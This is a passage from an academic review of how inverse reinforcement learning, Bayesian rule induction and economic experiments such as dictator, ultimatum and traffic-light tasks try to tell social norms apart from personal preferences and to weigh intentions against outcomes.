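In the main test, 10 paths came from a walker who liked grass and 10 from one who liked rocks, on a 6 by 6 grid where neither could enter the water. MOCI received the paths in random order without labels. It marked the water cells as forbidden and learned each type's favourite terrain correctly, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither type had visited. In further tests, using more paths reduced the number of false constraints, and so did a threshold of 2. But at that threshold, the program marks a cell as forbidden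 only if it had predicted that at least about 86 per cent of paths would cross it, so it could miss any forbidden cell that is not at a bottleneck.

MOCI also gave water a negative weight for both types. This was correct because the simulated walkers disliked water, but they were also unable to enter it. Either fact would explain why they stayed out, so this result doesn't show that MOCI can distinguish a shared dislike from a ban. A forbidden patch of grass would have been a better test.

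Shah and colleagues compared MOCI on a 5 by 5 grid with two older methods that assume all demonstrators want the same thing. The mean squared error in identifying the forbidden cells was 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference, 0.36 for inverse constrained reinforcement learning and 0.027 for MOCI, which is equivalent to less than one wrong cell on the grid. However, modelling different types of walker seems to contribute little to this result. Over 50 runs, MOCI's average error was 0.0267 with one type of walker and 0.0233 with two, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

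The method assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm. Only cells that nobody entered can become constraints, so a single visit permanently rules a cell out as a constraint. This was safe in a simulation where walkers could not enter water, but one speeding driver would keep the method from inferring a speed limit. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that MOCI cannot handle a limit that people occasionally break.

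### Rules that agents can break

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, allow for breaches of norms. Their simulated agents collect apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply only to one of these roles.

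A prohibition in this world rules out an action that has a particular result, such as moving onto a cell that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

Each agent maximises its own reward R minus the expected cost of breaking norms:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h).

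The sum runs over candidate norms ν. P(ν) is the agent's confidence that the norm exists, C(ν) is how averse the agent is to breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history h breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. Because ν depends on the history, it can represent norms such as taking turns. An agent that moved to another community could also lower P(ν) without changing R. This is close to what Malle and colleagues want, which is for each norm to have its own entry.

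A newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a probability of 0.05. It then watches the others and updates each probability by Bayes' rule, according to how much more or less likely their actions would be if the norm existed.

Suppose an agent has five equally attractive actions, and a candidate norm forbids one of them with a penalty of 1, the value Oldenburg and Tan used. Without the norm, each action has a probability of 0.2. With the norm, the forbidden action is only e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as likely as each of the others, so its probability falls to 0.084 and each of the others rises to 0.229. Every compliant action multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.229/0.2, or 1.14, while a breach multiplies them by 0.42. The newcomer adopts a norm when its confidence reaches 0.95. Reaching that level from 0.05 takes 44 compliant actions, and one breach cancels about six of them.

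The newcomer has a large advantage over someone watching diners, because it already has a model of what the others want. Every agent in these experiments got a reward of 1 for an apple, so if an agent walked around an apple in a neighbour's territory, the newcomer could rule out indifference to apples. In the tray model, this would be like knowing every diner's u in advance, which would make n easy to calculate.

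In the main experiment, three experienced agents, one in each role, followed five norms while a newcomer watched them for 300 steps. By the end, the newcomer had adopted 83 per cent of their norms (its recall), but only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real (its precision). After 75 steps, recall had been 25 per cent and precision 47 per cent, so watching for longer led it to adopt more real norms but also more false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 6 per cent. These averages imply roughly nine to twelve false norms per newcomer, whether the experienced agents followed one norm or five.

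Some false norms were almost right. A newcomer that correctly believed cleaners must act when the river was 30 per cent dirty often also adopted a similar rule for 40 per cent, because it updated each rule without considering whether another already explained what it saw. Other false norms concerned situations that never arose. Newcomers inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the other agents had kept it cleaner than that. Oldenburg and Tan call these norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". These prohibitions resemble MOCI's false constraints in cells that nobody visited.

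The newcomer could also miss a real norm. Farmers were obliged to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the map to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this obligation was only 0.4. It could not represent a norm that agents tried to follow but found difficult, so it often concluded that the norm did not exist.

### Norms that outlast their founders

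A norm can survive after everyone who first held it has gone. To test this, Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents, two in each role. Only three of them knew the norms at the start. The agents died at different times, and when one died, a newcomer with the same role but almost no belief in any norm replaced it.

A prohibition against taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it by watching all five other agents. The obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. Agents that were unsure about the norms also chose again every ten steps which ones to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through and left less evidence for the next generation.

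Survival of this kind is not enough to identify a norm in this simulation. People normally take their tastes with them when they leave, but every newcomer here wanted apples as much as the agent it replaced, so a habit that all of them enjoyed would have survived too.

In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and nobody to learn from. They tried out possible rules, saw one another apparently following them, and came to agree on several. Many of these rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. The rules would not count as norms under Malle and colleagues' definition, because the agents followed them without demanding that others do the same.

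### Asking people what is allowed

In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) developed the method that Malle and colleagues credit with separating norms from one person's quirks. They showed people photographs of places such as a library and a jogging path, and asked whether various actions were allowed there. For the library, 99 per cent accepted the actions that earlier participants had most often listed as permitted there, while 43 per cent accepted actions from the lists for other places.

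A program then received 30 people's answers about each of two places, one person at a time. For each action it kept an interval [α, β], where α measures the support for the view that people may do it and 1 − β measures the support for the opposite view. The interval began as [0, 1], representing complete ignorance. It narrowed as answers came in, and its centre moved towards the proportion who said yes. The program correctly learned that running is acceptable on a jogging path and unacceptable in a library.

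This is a good way to separate one person's odd opinion from a general one. But the people who answered had already separated norms from preferences, because the question was about what is allowed, not what they like or do. The program's success therefore doesn't show that the distribution of behaviour would be enough to separate the two.

Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a program could also learn from behaviour, by treating a student who reads in a library as endorsing the permission to read there. But in another of their examples, a visitor sees someone eating in an armchair despite a sign that bans food. The same reasoning would treat the eater as endorsing a permission to eat, which the library denies.

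Obligations are even harder to infer. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle propose in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* that someone who is quiet in a library be treated as endorsing an obligation to be quiet. By the same reasoning, everyone who takes milk in their coffee would count as endorsing an obligation to take milk, the confusion that the coffee-shop example of Malle and colleagues was meant to prevent.

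The companion paper also tested the effect of uncertainty about an agent's location. In the library, 42 per cent of participants said that talking was permitted, while all of them permitted it in a boardroom. A simulated agent that always identified its room correctly ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. An agent whose location was uncertain near the boardroom door counted some observations towards both rooms and ended with [0.57, 0.78]. This second interval was narrower because the agent had used more data, but it did not contain the true figure of 0.42.

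### A reward function for each norm

In 2020, the year in which Malle and colleagues published their objection, Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, called IRL "a powerful tool with infinite potential" for learning norms. Their program gives the agent's task one reward function, R₀, and each of K norms another. It combines them as

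R = Σ φₖ(s, c) Rₖ(s), summed from k = 0 to K,

where s is the state of the task, c is the context, and the activation weights φₖ add up to 1. The program learns both the rewards and the weights from demonstrations.

In one simulation, a robot waiter crosses a 15 by 15 map to the kitchen. On the way, it should serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the rest. If each of ten guests either wants a drink or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts, but the program needs only one reward function per guest and one for the task. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of guests, while the running times of three standard inverse reinforcement learning methods grew exponentially. After training on an expert's demonstrations, the robot served and avoided guests about as well as the expert.

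In another simulation, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should meet the runner at a supply point only if the runner stops to rest. With five supply points, the program learned when to help and when to keep away. Bayesian IRL, the only standard method fast enough to compare, learned this less well.

These results answer part of the objection by showing that IRL can learn several context-dependent rewards without merging them into one. But Guo and colleagues assume that the expert complies with the norms, and their program does not distinguish a norm from the expert's own taste. If the expert liked chatting to one guest, the program could learn a "norm" of visiting that guest. The program also never represents the waiter's general norm, which is to serve people who want serving. The context in that case consists of what individual guests want, and the program learns a separate reward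 for each guest.

### Values and experts kept apart

Other methods keep several rewards separate without treating any of them as a norm. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people in a society agree on what values such as efficiency and sustainability mean, but differ in how much they care about each.

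In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency gives the city route 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway although it is slower. Her choice alone would not reveal what either value means to her. The method therefore also uses comparisons from experts, who say which of two routes is better for one value at a time. A program can learn a reward function for each value from these comparisons, then estimate a driver's weights from her choices.

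In this model, people share the meaning of the values, but the model does not separately represent what they are expected to do. Norms enter only through the environment, where breaking a norm may lead to a state in which someone has detected and punished the violation. That would describe the diner who returns her tray to avoid reproach. To explain the diner who returns it when nobody could catch her, the model would need some value that returning the tray promotes.

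*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then uses a person's comparisons between pairs of behaviours to decide how much weight each reward should get. In one test, a robot could use a fire extinguisher or escort six lost people to safety. It learned from 50 demonstrations that escorting people was valuable. After ten comparisons it consistently rescued everyone, and after 25 it also spent more time on the fire.

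Their other test shows how their method differs from MOCI. A delivery robot received demonstrations from one expert who helped people and another who cleaned dirty tiles. Both avoided breaking vases. Under MOCI's assumption, avoiding breakages would be a norm, while helping and cleaning would be individual preferences. Peschl and colleagues call all three norms. Their method learns a reward from each expert without separating out what the two have in common, so both rewards include protecting vases. If a user's answers then shift weight from these rewards to fast delivery, protecting vases also loses weight, even if the user never meant to permit breakages.

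In *MA-UITD*, the most recent of these methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer what each animal in a group wants while accounting for what it expects the others to do. They have applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together. They look for "reward compatibility rather than reward identification", meaning a reward that fits the behaviour but may not be the true one. Applied to diners, the method would probably count a norm as part of each diner's own reward, as the method of Villin and Dimitrakakis does.

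### A taste that everyone has and a norm that many break

Suppose one table in the food hall stands beside the bins and nobody sits there because of the smell. MOCI would forbid the table unless its designer had included smell among the features. A newcomer built like Oldenburg and Tan's would make the same mistake if its model of the diners left out their dislike of the smell.

Observing more diners would correct a mistake that arose by chance, since somebody would eventually sit at a table that had stayed empty by luck. It would not stop a program from mistaking avoidance of a bad smell for a norm. If the program expects 10 per cent of diners to choose the table, the probability that none of a hundred does so by chance is about 1 in 40,000. The program would be right to conclude that something keeps people away, but it still could not tell whether anyone would object if they sat there.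 It would learn more from one diner with a blocked nose, because the smell would not affect that diner's choice.

Norms that people often break lead to the opposite mistake. Before Singapore began to enforce tray return, diners at its hawker centres returned 65 per cent of their trays. MOCI could not infer a rule against leaving trays, because many diners left them. If set to fit two types of diner, it would probably infer one type that likes returning trays and one that doesn't, and so treat the whole norm as a difference in taste.

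Oldenburg and Tan's method tolerates some breaches, but in the example with five actions the newcomer's confidence in a norm grows only if agents take the forbidden action less than 13.5 per cent of the time. Above that rate, further observations tend to make it more certain that the norm doesn't exist. Allowing for weaker norms would lower the penalty for a breach in the model and raise this limit towards 20 per cent, the rate without any norm. It would also make the program quicker to infer a norm from a mild dislike.

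### What enforcement would add

Reactions to a breach could help with both mistakes, because people tend to object when someone breaks a norm but not when someone has unusual tastes. None of these methods learned from such reactions in its experiments.

| Method | What differs between individuals | What they share | Role of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Weights on terrain | Cells that nobody can enter | None |
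| Oldenburg and Tan | Roles | Prohibitions and obligations | Possible in the model, absent from the experiments |
| Sarathy and colleagues | Answers about what is allowed | Permissions that most people endorse | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Nothing | A reward function for each norm | The norm rewards stand for sanctions, but nobody punishes anyone |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Weights on values | The meaning of each value | Punishment can be part of the environment |
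| Peschl and colleagues | A reward function for each expert | Nothing that the method separates out | None |

Oldenburg and Tan deliberately left out sanctions to study how agents learn norms separately from why they obey them. They note that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it, and that their model could include sanctions.

A small extension of their method shows how useful that evidence could be. Suppose that somebody complains about 10 per cent of abandoned trays where tray return is a norm, and about 0.5 per cent where it is not. A program that starts with a confidence of 0.05 that the norm exists would raise it to 0.97 after observing three complaints about 30 abandoned trays. With no complaints, its confidence would fall below 0.01. If 35 per cent of diners leave their trays, the program would need to observe about 86 lunches to see 30 abandoned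 trays, so breaches, which make the norm hard for the other methods to detect, would help this one detect it.

The program would also have to track who complains. Complaints from three strangers suggest that tidy tables are a norm in the hall, but three complaints from the diner's aunt may show only that she likes tidy tables.

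## Experiments on how people tell norms from personal wants

People face the same problem as these programs when they eat somewhere unfamiliar, and they often seem to solve it after watching only a few strangers. Tan and Ong studied how people do this with two short illustrated stories and 200 participants in the United States. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, can then ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street while Darcy watches.

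Each participant read both stories and answered one of five sets of questions about each. In four of the sets, participants estimated the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, such as how likely the tray norm was to exist, and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray with and without it. In the fifth, participants were told what the characters had done and judged what they wanted and whether the norm existed. Tan and Ong put the answers to the first four sets into several models, then compared the models' predictions with the answers to the fifth, which came from about 50 people per story.

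| Model of how people act | Correlation, tray story | Correlation, littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and wants both affect actions, and norms also affect wants | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and wants both affect actions, but wants are independent of norms | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing wants | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wants only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

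The full model, in the first row, did best in the littering story. In the tray story it did worse than the two models below it and no better than a model that left norms out. A model without norms cannot explain why anyone's belief in a norm would change. It could still produce a high correlation if most of the variation was in judgements about what Bailey and Casey wanted, because the correlation combines those judgements with the ones about norms. Tan and Ong suspect that participants' ideas of how norms work varied too much for the tray story to single out one model.

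The answers that went into the models are better evidence than the correlations. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to return the tray if the norm existed, whether or not Bailey wanted to, which counts against the idea that norms affect behavior only through wants. They also thought the norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return it, so they did not seem to see wants as independent of norms. Both results held for littering too. People therefore seem to treat norms and wants as separate but related causes of behavior.

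### How enforcement restores belief in a norm

Participants' belief in the norm fell when they learned that Bailey had left the tray, then rose again when they learned that Casey had asked Bailey to return it.

Bayes' rule explains both changes. Suppose an observer is at first 70 per cent sure that the norm exists, and expects Bailey to leave the tray with a probability of 0.3 if it does and 0.7 if it doesn't. Seeing the abandoned tray lowers the observer's confidence to 50 per cent. Suppose also that Casey would ask for the tray's return with a probability of 0.4 under the norm and 0.1 without it. The request then raises the observer's confidence to 80 per cent, higher than before Bailey broke the norm. If Casey says nothing, the observer's confidence falls to 40 per cent.

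Casey's request also made participants more confident that Casey wanted the tray returned. One request is evidence for both a norm and a personal want, and people seem to attribute it partly to each. Each story had only one potential enforcer, so Tan and Ong did not test whether people treat complaints from several strangers as stronger evidence of a norm.

Bailey's restaurant is fictional, so the stories also have no right answer. The experiment shows that people distinguish norms from wants in their reasoning, but it cannot measure how often they do so correctly.

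### Paying people to report a norm

Economists can measure a norm without inferring it from the behaviour they want to explain. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, described a choice to a group of people and asked them to rate each option on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Each person earned an extra 5 or 10 dollars if their rating of one randomly chosen option matched the most common rating in their session. This gave people a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion. A diner who thought returning trays was pointless would still earn more by rating it inappropriate to leave a tray behind, if she knew that most people in the room would do the same.

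Krupka and Weber applied this method to two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous partner. In the giving version, the decider starts with 10 dollars and the partner with nothing. In the taking version, both start with 5 dollars, and the decider can give or take up to 5. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both, but the 199 raters judged them differently. These are the average ratings of four of the divisions, on a scale from −1 to 1:

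| Decider's money and partner's money | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people play one of the two versions for real money, in private. They assumed that the value of an option a to a decider is

u(a) = β × (dollars kept) + γ × N(a),

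where N(a) is the average rating from the first group. As in the tray model, choices are slightly random and favour options with a higher value. The best fit was β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from the lowest possible rating to the highest raises N by 2, so it is worth 2γ/β, or about 5.66 dollars, to the average decider.

In the giving version, keeping everything is worth 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07, and splitting equally is worth 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90. In the taking version, the values are 4.89 and 5.01, so the equal split becomes the better option. The model therefore predicts that the ratio of people who split equally to people who keep everything will be 0.84 in the giving version and 1.13 in the taking version. The actual ratios were 0.5 (8 to 16) and 1.13 (18 to 16). If we leave out the few deciders who gave away more than half, the share who split equally rose from 17 per cent in the giving version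 to 37 per cent in the taking version.

A reward function that depended only on the money each person ended up with could not explain this change, because the possible amounts were the same in both versions. The experiment also avoids the problem in the tray model, where an observer had to find both u and n from one sum, because other people's ratings measure how appropriate each option is, and appropriateness and money do not vary together across the options.

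The weights carried over fairly well to other experiments. In one, deciders could keep 10 dollars by leaving the game before their partner learned of it. The partner still got nothing, but raters scored the appropriateness of this option at −0.07 instead of −0.80, and when it was available, average sharing fell by about half. Fitting the model to that experiment gave almost the same value for appropriateness, 5.68 dollars. In a game with 5 dollars at stake, the value was 2.67, so a weight estimated at one level of stakes may be wrong at another.

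However, γ may measure more than concern for the norm. Someone who would dislike taking money in any community also behaves differently in the two versions, and if her dislike matches the common view, γ includes it as if it were respect for the norm. To separate personal dislike from respect for the norm, researchers would also need to measure each decider's own opinion.

### A replication and a simpler question

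Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating experiment with 751 people in the United States, about 150 of whom did the paid matching task. Only three of the 22 average ratings differed significantly from the original ones. Participants again rated taking as less appropriate than giving, by an average of 0.22 points across the divisions that favoured the decider.

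The replication also revealed a weakness in the method. About half of the people given the matching task failed, on their first attempt, a question about how it worked. Fewer than one in ten failed in a group that rated what they believed was socially appropriate, without trying to match anyone. This simpler question also produced a larger gap between giving and taking, of 0.43 points.

Huffman and colleagues used the new ratings to predict the original deciders' choices, without running the dictator games again. The ratings from the simpler question predicted those choices best, although the differences between methods were small. The researchers warn that such ratings may partly reflect personal opinions, which would matter more where people disagree about what is right. The ratings that best predicted behaviour may therefore separate norms from personal views less well than the others.

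### A rule that costs money to follow

The weight γ describes an average person. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) studied how much each individual cares about norms, and whether someone who follows one rule also follows others. They devised the traffic-light task that Gächter and colleagues later simplified. A participant walks a stick figure past five red lights, each of which turns green after five seconds. The participant starts with 8 euros and loses 0.08 euros per second. Someone who doesn't wait at any light can keep 6 euros, and waiting at all five reduces this to 4 euros.

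Most participants (552) read in the instructions that "the rule is to wait", and 62.5 per cent of them waited at every light. Another 48 read only that the lights would turn green after five seconds, and 12.5 per cent of them waited at every light.

This comparison separates the norm from personal wants in waiting, as a trip to another town does in tray return. If we treat each group as one typical person in the tray model, the log-odds of waiting are −1.9 without the rule and 0.5 with it, so u is about −1.9 and n is about 2.5. This estimate of n is probably too low, because a red light is likely to remind people of real traffic rules even without the stated rule. The estimate of u is also uncertain, because it depends on six people who waited.

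Kimbrough and Vostroknutov next used each person's waiting time to predict behaviour in games that involve other people. In a public goods game, four players each received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token a player put into a shared pot paid half a token to each of the four. For each token contributed, the contributor lost half a token and the group as a whole gained one. Without telling the 72 players, they grouped those who had waited longer together and those who had waited less together. Both kinds of group began by contributing about 58 per cent of their tokens. By the tenth round, the groups that had waited longer contributed 64 per cent and the others 29 per cent.

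In 28 unsorted groups, waiting time did not predict how much a player contributed, though it should have if rule-followers were simply more generous. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so one or two players who ignore it can lead the rest to stop. Consistent with this, 205 other people surveyed with Krupka and Weber's method rated keeping tokens as more acceptable when the other players had contributed little.

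The results from the other games were weaker. Among 67 deciders in a dictator game, the correlation between waiting time and giving was 0.19, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a trust game with 96 players, groups of rule-followers returned a larger share of the money entrusted to them but did not send more themselves. In an ultimatum game, where the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, waiting time did not predict offers, and it predicted rejections only when comparing extreme groups of seven people each.

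These correlations may be low partly because the traffic-light task is a noisy measure. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov mention a later version in which people follow a rule about which of two buckets to put balls in, and its correlation with dictator giving was 0.41. Gächter and colleagues describe a study that repeated the bucket task after a month and found that each person's tendency to follow the rule was stable. They also found that patient people were more likely to wait at the light, so waiting time measures something besides respect for rules.

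There is also a problem of identifiability. If the money to be divided is 2 and the norm is to split it equally, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov write the value of keeping x as

x − φ g(|x − 1|),

where φ is how sensitive the decider is to norms and g is the cost of departing from the equal split. If one person's φ is half as large as another's but her g is twice as large, the two make the same choices. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov therefore assume that g is the same for everyone, and note that they could not otherwise separate the two.

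### Preferences that depend on expectations

These experiments treat following a norm as something people value, alongside money. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes this preference conditional. She counts a rule as a social norm only if enough people know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

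She contrasts norms with habits such as brushing her teeth, which she would do whatever others did. But she would not ask for a salary based on her education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority.

On this account, a person who follows a norm is doing what she prefers, not acting against her wishes. Her preference for following the norm differs from her other preferences in what would change it. In the tray model, n would apply only while the diner held both expectations, and u would apply regardless. A reward function can represent this difference if its inputs include what the agent expects others to do and to approve of.

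People can have preferences that depend on others without following a norm. Bicchieri treats fashions as conditional preferences too, since people may want to wear what others wear even if nobody thinks they should. To identify a norm, an observer therefore has to show that a person's choice depends on whether others approve of it, as well as on what others do.

A person's choice also depends on what she believes others approve of, and she may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A landlord who acted on that estimate might refuse a couple because of a demand that hardly anyone made. A survey would detect this pressure only if it asked landlords what they thought others approved of, not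 just what they approved of themselves.

Gächter and colleagues tested how far people's choices depend on what they expect others to think and do. They asked participants in the simplified traffic-light task whether they would wait if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. Forty per cent said they would wait if fewer than a fifth disapproved, and 60 per cent said they would if more than four-fifths did. The share rose by a similar amount, from 36 to 60 per cent, when the question varied how many others waited.

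These averages combine several kinds of people. About 30 per cent began to wait once enough others did or approved, which fits Bicchieri's account. Around 23 per cent would wait regardless of what others did or thought. Gächter and colleagues see this as intrinsic respect for rules, but it would not count as following a social norm under the definitions of Bicchieri or of Malle and colleagues. A model with only two categories would have to class these people as either enjoying the wait or responding to a community's demand, and neither description fits them.

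### Data that separate norms from wants

An observer can ask the diner what she thinks others expect, which watching any number of her lunches would not reveal. The observer also needs to know how her choice changes when her expectations change, because some people expect disapproval and break the rule anyway.

Answers to hypothetical questions seem to predict the size of that change better than they predict how many people will comply. When Gächter and colleagues showed participants the recorded moves of up to six real people, between 57 and 81 per cent waited, depending on how many of those people had followed the rule. That range is about as wide as the one in the hypothetical answers, but the rates are about 20 percentage points higher.

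Enforcement is evidence of a norm, but it also gives people a reason to comply. Mild enforcement, however, may change behaviour very little. In another experiment by Gächter and colleagues, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity, and 61 per cent of participants waited. Adding a 10 per cent chance that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings raised the share who waited only to 62 per cent, while a 90 per cent chance raised it to 78 per cent. An observer would therefore measure a norm better in a hall with occasional mild complaints than in one with frequent fines, because the complaints would change behaviour little while still showing that people demand compliance.

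Observing people in private helps to rule out fear of reproach as their motive. The deciders in Krupka and Weber's experiment put their money into envelopes alone in a hallway, and many still shared it. But private behaviour alone cannot show whether they were following a norm or liked sharing.

The observer can learn more by combining these kinds of data. If the diner returns her tray when nobody can see her, but stops after learning that nobody in the hall minds if people leave their trays, she was probably following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. If she keeps returning it, she may like returning trays, or she may have adopted the rule as her own. To find out which, the observer would need to know what she did before she learned the norm.

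## Experiments on how people weigh intentions and outcomes

When the diner does leave a tray behind, other people's response may depend on why she left it. If she ran out to help someone who had collapsed, few would reproach her, even though the cleaner still has to collect the tray. Economists and psychologists have measured how much such reasons matter, using the money people give up to punish one another and their ratings of blame. The results bear on the second half of Malle and colleagues' objection, that a reward function does not distinguish reward for intentions from reward for outcomes.

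### One offer in four games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the suggestion, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people reject offers of less than a fifth of the sum with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, according to *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2005).

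A low offer is both a bad outcome for the responder and a sign of greed. To separate the two, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave proposers 10 points and at most two ways to divide them. One option was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2). The alternative varied from game to game, and in one game 8/2 was the only option.

In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to rate imaginary divisions of 10 francs from −100 (most unkind) to 100 (most kind), given what else the other person could have chosen. The last column of the table shows their ratings of 8/2 in the most similar situations. The survey's alternatives to 8/2 were 5/5 and 2/8 for the first row, and 9/1 and 10/0 for the last.

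| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Kindness rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −71 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −48 |
| None | 18% | −32 |
| 10/0 | 9% | −9 |

No utility function that depends only on final payoffs can produce these four rates. Accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8 in every game, and rejecting gives both 0. Let u(x, y) be the responder's utility when she gets x and the proposer gets y. She rejects the offer if u(0, 0) is greater than u(2, 8), and neither number depends on what else the proposer could have done. She would therefore reject 8/2 in all four games or in none.

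Different tastes can't explain why the rejection rate varies between games, because the share of people who prefer 0/0 to 8/2 would be the same in each game. Randomness can't explain it either, if the chance of a rejection depends on the difference between the two utilities. An inverse reinforcement learning program that recorded only final payoffs could do no better than predict the average rate, about 25 per cent, in every game. That is far too low when the alternative is 5/5 and nearly three times the actual rate when it is 10/0. The argument does not apply to a reward function whose inputs include the proposer's options.

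### Models based on outcomes and on intentions

The best-known outcome-based model is inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. For two people, in the form given by Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, it is

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0),

where α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other and β how much she dislikes having more. The model fits behaviour in ordinary ultimatum games well. Here, accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting it is worth 0, so a responder rejects it if α is above 1/3. To match the first game, 44 per cent of responders would need an α above 1/3, and to match the last, only 9 per cent.

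At the other extreme, in a model that Matthew Rabin published in 1993, people judge an offer only by comparing it with what the proposer could have offered instead. If the proposer had no choice, the offer is neither kind nor unkind. The model therefore predicts that nobody will give up 2 points to punish it, but 18 per cent of responders did.

Falk and Fischbacher therefore combine the two ideas. In a game where the responder moves once, her utility is

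U = π + ρ × (θΔ) × σ.

Here π is her own payoff and ρ is how strongly she cares about returning kindness or unkindness. The outcome term Δ is the payoff she expects minus the payoff the proposer expects, so it is negative when the proposer's is larger. The term σ is how much her response raises or lowers the proposer's payoff compared with what the proposer expected. The intention factor θ is 1 if the proposer had a real alternative. Otherwise it equals ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the outcome alone matters to her.

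Let p be the probability that the responder accepts, and suppose that the proposer expects this correctly. With payoffs as shares of the 10 points, Δ is 0.2p − 0.8p = −0.6p. Rejecting the offer instead of accepting it takes 0.8 from the proposer, so it adds ρ × 0.6pθ × 0.8 = 0.48ρθp to her utility from reciprocity. It also costs her 0.2. The two are equal when

p = 0.2 / (0.48ρθ) = 5 / (12ρθ).

If this value is above 1, she always accepts. Otherwise p settles at this value. If the proposer were surer that the responder would accept 8/2, the offer would seem more unkind, and she would want to reject it.

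When the alternative is 5/5, θ is 1. When the alternative is 10/0 or there is none, θ is ε, because the proposer could not have treated the responder better. Falk and Fischbacher also use ε when the alternative is 2/8, arguing that nobody can reasonably ask the proposer to accept such a bad deal. With ρ = 0.75 and ε = 0.68, the model gives a rejection rate of 44 per cent in the 5/5 game and 18 per cent in the other three.

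Two adjustable numbers can always match two rates, so the fit is not evidence for these values. The model correctly predicts that people reject 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered an equal split. But it predicts the same rate for the other three games, where the actual rates were 27, 18 and 9 per cent. The kindness ratings fall in the same order as the rejection rates, which suggests that people see some intentions as more unkind than others and that a factor with only two values in these games is too coarse.

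To use this model, an observer needs to know the proposer's options and what each player expected.

### Paying to punish bad luck

Other experiments test the role of outcomes by leaving the decision to chance. In 1995 Sally Blount compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers that a computer drew at random. Responders were willing to accept less from the computer, but some still rejected very low offers. They were no more willing to accept low offers from a neutral third party than ordinary low offers, which is puzzling, because a third party's offer does not show that the proposer is greedy either. Fehr and Schmidt, who review several of these experiments, suspect flaws in Blount's design. One treatment deceived participants about who made the offers, and in two of the three treatments people had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning which role they had.

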